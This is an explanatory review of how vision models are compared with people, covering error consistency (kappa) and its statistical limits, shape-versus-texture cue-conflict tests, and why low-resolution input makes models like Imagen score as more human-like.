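The copying story explains why the limit is so low. A model that copies the person's results also copies the person's errors, at a rate of one in five. With only 5% errors of its own to show, it can't have copied more than a quarter of the results. The limit on κ is 0.35 and not 0.25 because, with unequal accuracies, κ is the probability of copying multiplied by a factor:

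2p(1 − p) / (1 − expected agreement),

where p is the accuracy of the observer who gets copied. Here the factor is 0.32 / 0.23, or about 1.4. It equals 1 for any model if people are right on exactly half of the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images on which they are.

A perfect model has a κ of 0 with any person who makes errors, because it agrees with them only on the images they get right, which is as often as chance predicts. If the person is also perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. As *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out, a model whose accuracy approaches 100% must lose its error consistency with people, so past some point higher accuracy conflicts with higher error consistency.

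A given difference in accuracy lowers the maximum possible κ far more when both accuracies are near the top of the scale than when they lie on either side of 50%. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) prove in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that two observers whose accuracies differ by d can't have a κ above (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). For a difference of 15 points, that limit is 0.71, twice the limit in the example, but a pair can reach it only if their accuracies are evenly spaced around 50%, at 57.5% and 42.5%.

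Pooling easy and hard images causes the opposite problem, because it can produce a high κ even when two observers' errors are unrelated within each set. For example, suppose both observers get 95% right on clean images and 15% right on very noisy ones, with a κ of 0 within each set. If the two sets are mixed in equal numbers, the observers agree on 82.5% of the images against an expected 50.5%, so κ is 0.65. It is high only because noise makes images harder for both observers. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues therefore computed κ separately for each level of each distortion, then averaged the results.

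The usual reference for a model's score is the human-human ceiling, the average κ between pairs of people, but a model can exceed this ceiling. Suppose two people are each right on half of the images and agree on half, so that κ between them is 0. A model that matches both wherever they agree, and matches each on half of the remaining images, agrees with each person 75% of the time and has a κ of 0.5 with both. This can happen when the model's pattern of right and wrong answers is typical of people, since an individual's pattern often isn't. Among the ten people in *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs.

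### Networks that fail alike

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ResNet-152. They used ordinary photographs, silhouettes, outlines ("edges") and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people had classified each of the three altered sets.

They also tested CORnet-S, a network that its designers modelled on the visual system of primates. It is recurrent, meaning that some of its activity loops back for further processing. CORnet-S had the leading score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match recordings from primate brains and the behaviour of primates, and its designers called it the best current model of the primate visual pathway for objects. On cue-conflict images, the average κ for various pairs was:

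| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S failed on nearly the same images as an ordinary feedforward network, and its errors were no more human-like than those of AlexNet, which was seven years older. Errors were generally more consistent between networks than between people. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or outlines. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

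Some of the low κ values were unavoidable, however, because a large gap in accuracy limits how high κ can go. On cue-conflict images, counting the shape as the right answer, people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 got 18%, so κ couldn't exceed about 0.12. On outlines the figures were 87% and 14%, and the limit was about 0.05. A κ near zero on outlines therefore mostly reflects the network's low accuracy and gives almost no information about which outlines it found hard. Silhouettes were a fairer test, because people averaged 75% and ResNet-50 got 54%, so κ could have reached 0.56.

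Qian and colleagues make the same criticism using the outlines, and add that networks can agree closely because they favour the same categories. If two networks answer "bottle" to every image, both are right on the bottles and wrong on everything else, so κ is 1 even though neither has recognised anything. Real networks do this to a lesser degree, and Qian and colleagues attribute much of it to averaging label probabilities within each category. When they instead fitted a new classifier to each network's last internal layer, the networks became more accurate on outlines, favoured particular categories less, and agreed with one another much less.

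They then ran a similar analysis on recordings from two monkeys, fitting classifiers to the activity of visual neurons and treating the output as the monkey's "decision". The average κ was 0.23 between networks, about the same as the 0.22 between the monkeys, but only 0.13 between a network and a monkey. So the networks' unusual uniformity largely disappeared, but the gap between networks and brains remained.

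Averaging a network's probabilities is the best rule only if they are reliable, and on outlines they evidently weren't. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, because both were 18% accurate on cue-conflict images and so had the same accuracy limit. A shared bias towards certain categories could still have inflated their score of 0.711.

### Whether more data closed the gap

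By 2021 some models matched or beat people's accuracy, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether they also made the same errors as people. CLIP came closest on average across all 17 datasets, but its errors still matched people's clearly less than people's errors matched each other's.

The average combines two different patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blur and cue-conflict images, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly, and models with more training data did better on both. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images were more consistent with people's errors than with those of standard networks, which had not been true of any earlier model. On the other twelve datasets, more accurate models did not have higher error consistency with people.

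The five datasets in the first group are the ones on which people were still more accurate than the models. Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, which probably explains part of the split. Gains in accuracy raise that limit until models match people, and lower it after that. Klein and colleagues ranked the 52 models by error consistency, and Noisy Student, the most accurate, came only 43rd.

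Training data mattered for agreement between models too. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images pick up the same shortcuts, meaning features that happen to predict the label in those images, and so fail in the same places. If that's right, changing the training images should separate two networks more than changing the architecture does. They compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different network trained on the same photographs, and with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings:

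| κ between ResNet-50 and | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Outlines | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, repainted training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The prediction holds in every column, though only narrowly for silhouettes. Accuracy may again explain some of the largest differences, since a network trained on repainted photographs should be much better at recognising them.

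Later studies have found higher scores, but a gap remains. On the artificial distortions of *LAION-C*, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked people and 20 models questions about images and compared each model with the consensus of the participants, and the best models scored about 0.4. A single participant agreed with the others at 0.63 and 0.51 in the two conditions with longer viewing, but only at 0.37 and 0.39 in the two with brief viewing. This human ceiling can be much lower when people get less time, so a model's score means little without the ceiling for the same viewing conditions. The gap may be narrowing for the strongest multimodal models. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of perceptual grouping, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be right on the items that most people got right (a correlation of 0.81 with people's accuracy on each item).

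### How certain the scores are

Studies don't always report confidence intervals for these scores. Klein and colleagues supply them with a bootstrap. If a person and a model have both classified 400 images, the procedure is:

1. Draw 400 images at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute κ on the drawn images.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
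4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For a score that averages over people, levels and datasets, they repeat the whole calculation on each draw.

The intervals are wide. With a true κ of 0.5 and 400 images, the interval spans about 0.2, roughly the whole gap between people and models in the 2021 study. Interval widths usually shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so 1,000 images would give a width of about 0.13, and the 160 silhouettes or outlines used in 2020 would give about 0.3. When accuracy is near perfect, the estimates are also too low, because in some draws one observer makes no errors, which sets κ to 0.

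Before collecting data, an experimenter can use the copying model to see how much estimates of κ would scatter. They fix the two accuracies and a true κ, then simulate results for, say, 500 images many times over. Klein and colleagues also provide a significance test that simulates pairs of observers with unrelated errors and counts how often their κ is at least as far from 0 as the observed one.

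As a rule of thumb, they advise at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%. An accuracy near 75% also keeps participants motivated over so many trials. However, this advice conflicts somewhat with their other recommendation, that people should be right on half of the images so that κ equals the probability of copying. If people are 75% accurate and a model is 90% accurate, κ is 1.25 times that probability. Both goals are reasonable, but an experimenter has to choose between them or report this factor.

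Bootstrapping the 2021 data supported the main finding, that people agree with one another more than models agree with people, but not most of the differences between models. Although CLIP ranked first, each model's confidence interval overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking. In a re-analysis of Brain-Score, any of the top ten models after CLIP could have been second. The intervals for that analysis had to be estimated by simulation because the benchmark doesn't store individual trials.

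They also compared the original ranking of the 52 models with the ranking from each bootstrap draw, and got an average Kendall's τ of 0.88. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.88 therefore means that 94% of pairs keep their order and 6% swap, or about 80 of the 1,326 pairs. They instead take 0.88 to be the chance that a pair keeps its order, which makes the ranking seem less stable than it is. Readers still shouldn't make much of two models being a few places apart.

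Checking whether intervals overlap is also an imprecise way to compare two models. All 52 models classified the same images, so an unusually hard sample of images tends to lower many scores together, and the difference between two models can be more certain than either score. Bootstrapping that difference is a better test of whether one model makes more human-like errors than another. Resampling images still leaves out the uncertainty from testing only four people, as in most of the 2021 datasets, and pairs of people can differ as much as they did in *More Accurate, Less Human*.

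### Whether the wrong answers are the same

Suppose two models misclassify the same photographs of bears, one as cats and the other as books, and a person calls them dogs. Both models have the same error consistency with the person, because κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) proposed a second measure, misclassification agreement, in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* to capture differences in which wrong label is chosen. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students may fail the same questions just because the questions were hard, but if they also pick the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding.

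Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers got wrong, and applies Cohen's formula to the labels they gave:

MA = (share with the same wrong label − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

The chance level depends on how often each observer gives each label. For each category, one multiplies the two observers' shares of wrong answers that name that category, then adds up the products. Suppose a person and a model both misclassify the same 50 images and give the same wrong label for 20 of them, or 40%, when 10% is expected by chance. Then MA = (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.33. If two networks call every image a bottle, all of their agreement is expected by chance, so the measure is undefined rather than high.

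The measure needs a lot of data because it discards every image that either observer got right. In the example with 80% accuracy and a κ of 0.25, only about 80 of 1,000 images would remain.

Xu and colleagues compared κ with misclassification agreement on 14 of the 2021 datasets. Many pairs of observers had high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images, where both observers failed often but guessed differently. Others had low κ but high misclassification agreement, mostly on easier images, where the observers shared few errors but tended to make the same mistake when they did. On both measures, pairs of models were generally the most alike, followed by pairs of people, then pairs of one person and one model.

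*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* split the images by difficulty and found that moderate distortions often create "false leads", which draw several people to the same wrong answer. Moderate blur and moderate uniform noise produced similar κ between people, but people agreed far more on the wrong answer under noise. As distortions got stronger, agreement on the wrong answer fell faster than κ. With strongly reduced contrast, κ between people stayed high, but they hardly agreed at all on the wrong answer.

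Several models came close to people's level of agreement on wrong answers under moderate distortion, but almost all scored below people on κ. Some of what misleads people evidently misleads models too, though models also misclassify images that people find easy.

### What error consistency shows about strategy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced the measure to learn about strategy, meaning the algorithm that leads from image to answer. They call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. To show why similar errors aren't sufficient, they give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that take different steps but always return the same list.

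Systems that share a strategy don't necessarily make similar errors. If one program runs twice on the same images, and random interference spoils 20% of its answers each time, the strategy is the same in both runs but the errors are unrelated and κ is 0. People are noisy in this way too, which is one reason they don't agree perfectly with one another. A low κ is therefore evidence of a different strategy only if people reach a clearly higher κ among themselves on the same images, and if the model's accuracy would have allowed it to do so too. In the 2020 experiments, silhouettes met these conditions far better than outlines.

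A low κ doesn't show where in their processing two systems differ. When Qian and colleagues replaced the final step that turns a network's activity into one of sixteen answers, the κ between networks changed substantially, even though every earlier layer stayed the same. A low κ may therefore reflect a difference in that final step alone.

Two observers can have a high κ without sharing a strategy, because some images are hard for almost any observer. As *More Accurate, Less Human* shows, κ is a rescaled covariance between the two observers' results, so it measures how far they find the same images difficult. A system that goes by outline and one that goes by texture will both fail on a boat that fills a tiny corner of the picture. Systems that rely on different cues can also reach the same answers when an object keeps both its shape and its texture. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* suggests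 this as one reason why convolutional networks agree with people better under moderate distortion than under severe distortion.

There is some evidence that networks that make similar errors also have similar internal activity. Across pairs of networks, Xu and colleagues found that both κ and misclassification agreement correlated with a standard measure of internal similarity, and that the correlations were strong within a single dataset. Those networks had mostly trained on the same photographs. Xu and colleagues had no recordings from human brains, so they could not test whether the correlation holds between a network and a person.

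## Testing whether a model goes by shape or by texture

Researchers use cue-conflict images to find out which cues a model or a person follows, because error consistency doesn't show this. One such image is a cat with an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. An observer who answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one who answers "elephant" has followed the texture.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used cue-conflict images to decide between two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. One is that the layers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, and the other is that networks mostly recognise textures. The second would explain why networks could still classify photographs with scrambled parts but did badly on sketches. Sketches and silhouettes alone couldn't settle the question, because a network that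 fails on a silhouette may be unable to use shape, or may just have seen very few solid black objects on a white background. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, and each contains evidence for both a shape answer and a texture answer.

### Making and scoring the images

Geirhos and colleagues made the images by style transfer, which uses the filters of an already trained network to describe shape and texture separately:

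1. Show the network a photograph of a cat and record how strongly each filter in a deep layer responds at each position. This record keeps the layout of the image and stands for its shape.
2. Show it a close-up of elephant skin and record how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over all positions: G<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> F<sub>ik</sub>F<sub>jk</sub>, where F<sub>ik</sub> is the response of filter i at position k. The sum keeps which features occur together but discards where they occur, so it stands for texture.
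3. Adjust the pixels of a new image little by little until its layout resembles the cat's and its sums resemble the elephant's.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, and the textures from 48 close-ups. The close-ups showed skin or fur for animals, and many copies side by side for manufactured objects, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study recognised every source picture. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape category and texture category, 1,280 in all. The two categories are the same in 80 of these images and conflict in the other 1,200.

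Ten people classified the images in the Tübingen laboratory, choosing among the usual sixteen icons. (The main text gives an exposure of 300 ms and the appendix 200 ms, but only 200 ms fits the stated length of a trial.) The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
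| People | 0.96 |
| AlexNet | 0.43 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 0.17 |

The researchers told ten other people to ignore texture, and this group gave almost the same answers. They told another ten to ignore shape and name the texture, but this group still leaned substantially towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find shape very hard to ignore. They also tested images with a simpler conflict, in which a texture fills the silhouette of another object. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the images are made.

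Researchers often cite *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) for the same claim, but its results were more mixed. Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with textures from other objects and gave them to VGG-19, which chose from 1,000 labels. Its first choice matched the shape five times, the texture four times, and neither 31 times. For instance, it classified an airplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet.

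Baker and colleagues then tested which aspect of shape the network could use. They rearranged the parts of six plain silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised. The right label stayed among the network's top five for five of the six, while people who saw the pictures for one second got only 28% right. When the researchers kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge, people got 92% right and the network got none. They inferred that the network uses short stretches of contour but not how they fit together. Six pictures are a small sample, and the sawtooth edge may have acted as a misleading texture, since the network's labels were often curly-haired breeds of dog. Still, the rearranged silhouettes had no surface texture, so "texture" is a poor description of what VGG-19 was using.

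### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose two models classify the 1,200 images as follows:

| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias | Shapes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 | 60 | 900 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Model B | 700 | 300 | 200 | 0.70 | 58% |

Model A has the higher shape bias, but Model B recognises almost three times as many shapes. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, VGG-19 named only one shape in eight, yet its nine answers that matched either the shape or the texture would give it a shape bias of 0.56, a slight preference for shape. A model that guesses at random scores 0.50, so damaging a texture-biased network until it guesses would raise its shape bias.

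*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports how often each network matched the shape and how often it matched the texture. A ResNet-50 that learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for one that learned them from labels. Most of this difference came from recognising fewer textures (29.8% compared with 48.2%), since the rotation-trained network recognised hardly any more shapes (14.2% compared with 13.5%).

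The score also depends on the list of permitted answers. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that convolutional networks choosing from a short list matched the shape on an average of 20% of the images and the texture on 30%. With all 1,000 labels available, the figures fell to 4% and 21%. The shape bias calculated from these averages fell from 0.40 to 0.16. Kim and colleagues prefer the full list because a network whose first choice is "rabbit" may get credit for "cat" if the short list doesn't include "rabbit". But the people in the experiment also chose from a short list, so giving networks the full list makes the comparison less equal.

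Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a sample of these images. Agreement between people, measured with a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore favour shape partly because the textures are hard to name after style transfer. This could also explain why people who tried to name the texture so often gave the shape.

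The replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture separately, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberry. A model scores 1 if the right label is its first choice out of all the labels, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Each cue gets its own score, so a loss of texture recognition isn't counted as a gain in shape recognition. However, the two scores come from different categories, so a gap between them may partly reflect which objects are easier to recognise.

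### What raises the score

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training images were responsible for the low scores, because texture alone is nearly enough to classify them. Networks restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape, had the right label among their top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Trained on these images, the restricted networks reached only 10%, but an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79%, and its shape bias rose from 0.22 to 0.81. It was also more accurate under most distortions, none of which it had seen in training. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower, at 60% compared with 76%, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs eliminated this loss.

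Hermann and colleagues got much of this effect without paintings. Standard training shows a network random crops as small as 8% of a photograph, which often cut off most of the object's outline. Larger crops, colour changes, blur, noise and longer training together raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.20 to 0.62. This time the network recognised more shapes (38%, compared with 12%) as well as fewer textures. Changing the architecture had less effect. CORnet-S, the network modelled on the primate visual system, scored only 0.20.

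Very large models score higher too. ViT-22B, a vision transformer from Google with 22 billion parameters, reached 0.87. It was also trained on far more images than the networks above, so its score doesn't show what size alone contributes.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific ability, joining separate fragments into one outline, in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They broke the contours of everyday objects into dots or short line segments that follow the contour, then removed some of the fragments. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 ms and chose from twelve categories. With only 35% of the fragments left, people were still right about half the time, while most models were barely above chance, even after the researchers fitted a new classifier to each model's last internal layer. Across 1,038 models, accuracy rose with the amount of training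 data (correlation 0.81), and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy.

People recognised objects much better from line segments than from dots, which suggests that they use the direction of each fragment to join it to the next. Models also did better with segments, and this advantage grew with the amount of training data. Networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues trained to recognise fragmented objects developed the same advantage, and had a stronger shape bias than networks trained specifically to use shape. This is better evidence for shape processing than a high score alone, because recognising an object from scattered fragments requires combining them.

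In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) instead imitated how human eyesight develops. Early in training, the network sees blurred images with little colour and no faint detail, and the images gradually improve to match the vision of a 25-year-old. Training ResNet-50 this way on 1.5 million photographs raised its shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old child. A milder version scored 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs.

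To find out which part of the diet mattered, Lu and colleagues trained networks on each part separately and on combinations. The full diet gave 0.85 in this comparison, poor contrast sensitivity alone gave 0.73, and blur alone gave only 0.41. Lu and colleagues imitated poor contrast sensitivity by deleting the weakest spatial frequencies in each image, which removes much of the texture and keeps the strong, coarse patterns that carry an object's outline. A network that saw the same stages in random order made fewer choices by shape. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a similar diet that also made networks trained on videos without labels more robust to distortions.

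Lu and colleagues describe their model's reliance on shape as the strongest reported so far. But Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that image generators used as classifiers had already matched people's reliance on shape.

### Choosing a cue and depending on it

A cue-conflict image shows which of two cues has more influence on a model's answer, but not whether the model could classify an ordinary image correctly without that cue. Suppose that in a network, an object's shape contributes 2 units of evidence for its category and its texture contributes 3. Texture then decides the answer on every cue-conflict image, so the shape bias is 0. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues support "cat". If the best wrong category has 1 unit of evidence, the network still answers "cat" when either cue is removed. If the best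 wrong category has 2.5 units, the network fails without texture, although its shape bias is still 0.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore measured dependence directly, by weakening one feature at a time in ordinary photographs. They also had three objections to the original images:

- The textures contain pieces of shape. A "clock texture" is a picture of many clocks, with their rims and hands.
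- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does.
- The icons on the response screen resemble silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

In their experiment, twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs from sixteen categories, with written category names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. To disrupt the overall shape, the researchers cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape. A smoothing filter that preserves edges weakened texture, and a greyscale version removed colour. These are the accuracies as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs:

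| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |

The standard ResNet-50's performance fell far more with the fine shuffle than with the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. This fits the results of Baker and colleagues, whose network also seemed to use short stretches of contour. A newer training procedure more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the fine shuffle without changing its architecture, so the weakness isn't built into convolutional networks.

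The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the manipulations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore perform worse on the shuffled images than on the smoothed ones. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates a grid of false edges, which may itself cause errors.

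Comparing people and networks on the same manipulation avoids the problem that manipulations differ in strength. Smoothing reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%. The network therefore depends more than people do on fine surface detail, and on local shape as well. Its use of local shape contradicts the idea that it uses only texture, but the smoothing result supports a weaker version of the original claim, namely that people can do without texture more easily than standard networks can.

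### From shape bias to the processing of shape

A human-like shape bias is weak evidence that a model processes shape as people do, and a model with a low shape bias may still represent shape internally. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of AlexNet, which usually classifies images by texture. Using activity from its last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in a cue-conflict image 78% of the time and the texture 66% of the time. Much of the shape information was lost only in the later layers that produce the answer. A low shape bias can therefore reflect how a network uses its representation rather than what the representation contains.

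A multimodal model's shape bias also depends on the prompt, so the figure is meaningful only together with that prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues asked several such models which of sixteen options best described each cue-conflict image, and got shape biases from 0.53 to 0.74. Changing only the wording of the request moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 0.49 and 0.72, with little effect on how often it chose either the shape or the texture category.

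A model that matches people on one pair of cues may not match them on another. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested seven other cue conflicts. When two pictures overlapped, people named the one in front 60% of the time, and the multimodal model Gemma-4-E4B did so 55% of the time. But when an image combined the coarse pattern of one object with the fine detail of another, people followed the coarse pattern 80% of the time and the model did so 42% of the time.

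Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against reading too much into a high shape-bias score. They used pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as trees or buildings, together form the outline of an unrelated object. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, which does very well on cue-conflict images, recognised only 14% of these hidden shapes, compared with 9% for a standard ResNet-50. Its internal representations grouped the pictures by scene rather than by hidden shape. It had apparently learned to disregard texture without learning to see how separate parts form a whole. A network trained on the strongest version of the infant diet recognised 36%, and its representations did group the pictures by shape, so its high shape bias reflects a more substantial change. Even so, it missed most of the hidden shapes, which people recognise easily.

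## Finding out why a model scores as human-like: the case of Imagen

A high shape bias or error consistency doesn't show what produced it. Researchers have studied the cause closely for Imagen, an image generator from Google. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used it as a classifier on the 17 datasets from 2021. Its error consistency (κ) with people was 0.31 and its shape bias was 0.99, both higher than any earlier model's, although nobody had trained it to classify images. They thought its training was the likely cause. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues later proposed that the cause was the low resolution of Imagen's input, which is 64 × 64 pixels. They found that removing fine detail from images also makes ordinary models score as more human-like.

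### Using an image generator as a classifier

Imagen is a diffusion model. In training, it receives noisy images and learns to remove the noise, with a caption as a guide. It can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a new caption. To classify an image, such as a dog with the texture of a clock, Jaini and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Have the model remove the noise once for each category, with the caption "A bad photo of a dog", then "A bad photo of a clock", and so on.
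3. Add up the squared differences between each result and the original image.
4. Repeat with other amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest average difference.

The average difference is a proxy for −log p(image | label), so the smallest average indicates the most probable label. Each difference is weighted by exp(−7t), where t is the noise level, from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5 the weight is only 0.03, so lightly noised images count most.

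They also tested Stable Diffusion, which does the same with a compressed version of the image, and Parti, which generates an image piece by piece and gives its probability directly. Here are the three generators with two models for comparison:

| Model | Input width in pixels | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
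| Parti | 256 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| CLIP | 224 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ViT-22B | 384 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The result mattered because of an old debate about how human vision works. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain infers the likely causes of what reaches the senses, which requires some model of how objects produce images. If generative training had made Imagen's errors human-like, that would be a hint that human vision works generatively too.

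Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion noise in particular explained Imagen's high shape bias. Imagen's reconstructions usually lacked texture, and across 60 models, better performance on blurred images correlated with a higher shape bias (0.59). So they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.57, and to 0.78 when the test images also had noise. They concluded that diffusion-style training was a crucial factor.

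Their experiment supports this for shape bias but not for error consistency. In the version with a shape bias of 0.78, error consistency (κ) fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.43. They acknowledged that their generators differed in size, training data and input resolution, any of which could matter.

### Blurring the input of an unchanged model

Images contain both coarse patterns, such as the general outline of a dog, and fine ones, such as its fur. Coarse patterns have low spatial frequencies and fine ones have high spatial frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones. Shrinking an image is a form of low-pass filtering. When a picture 224 pixels wide shrinks to 64, each new pixel replaces a block 3.5 pixels wide, so stripes that repeat more often than every seven pixels are lost.

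To find out what this does by itself, Wolff, Klein and colleagues took OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an image-text model with no generative training, and left all its weights as they were. In one condition they shrank the test images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The width of the blur, σ, determines how much contrast remains in stripes that repeat every d pixels:

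remaining contrast = exp(−2π²σ² / d²).

With σ = 2.5 pixels, stripes that repeat every 26 pixels keep 83% of their contrast, those that repeat every 13 pixels keep 48%, and those that repeat every 5 pixels keep less than 1%.

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
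| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Blurring the model's input images halved the gap that Imagen had left between models and people, from 0.12 to 0.06. The people in the comparison had seen the original images. Stronger blur kept raising the shape bias, but κ peaked at σ = 2.5 and then declined. A filter that kept only fine detail drastically lowered accuracy and gave a low κ.

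Blur had a similar effect on almost all the other models they tried, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 on blurred images, slightly higher than the ResNet-50 trained on noise. Training on blurred images has helped κ less, raising it only slightly in an earlier study and leaving it well below 0.2. Wolff, Klein and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way copes better with blur and so makes different errors.

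To test whether another filter would work better than blur, the researchers used an optimisation procedure to learn one, strengthening or weakening each spatial frequency to maximise κ while OpenCLIP stayed frozen. The procedure could have favoured any frequencies, but it again produced a low-pass filter. However, the filter had 12,544 adjustable values, and the researchers fitted and scored it on the same images, the benchmark's full set of fewer than 12,000. They limited overfitting by favouring smooth filters with few large values, but the score of 0.38 may still be too high an estimate for new images. They also used the benchmark to choose the blur width, but adjusting only one value leaves much less room for overfitting.

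### How much of Imagen's score the blur explains

These experiments show that low resolution is enough to produce scores like Imagen's. Testing directly whether it produced Imagen's own scores would require a version of Imagen that works at a higher resolution. In the closest comparison, where Imagen and OpenCLIP both get 64 × 64 images, OpenCLIP has the higher κ (0.35 against 0.31), so generative training isn't necessary for Imagen's level of error consistency. The models also differ in their training data, so generative training could still help a little.

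The difference between Imagen and CLIP may be too small to need explaining. Imagen's κ was only 0.03 higher, and Klein and colleagues found that models this close on the same benchmark have overlapping confidence intervals. The rise from 0.28 to 0.37 in OpenCLIP is three times as large.

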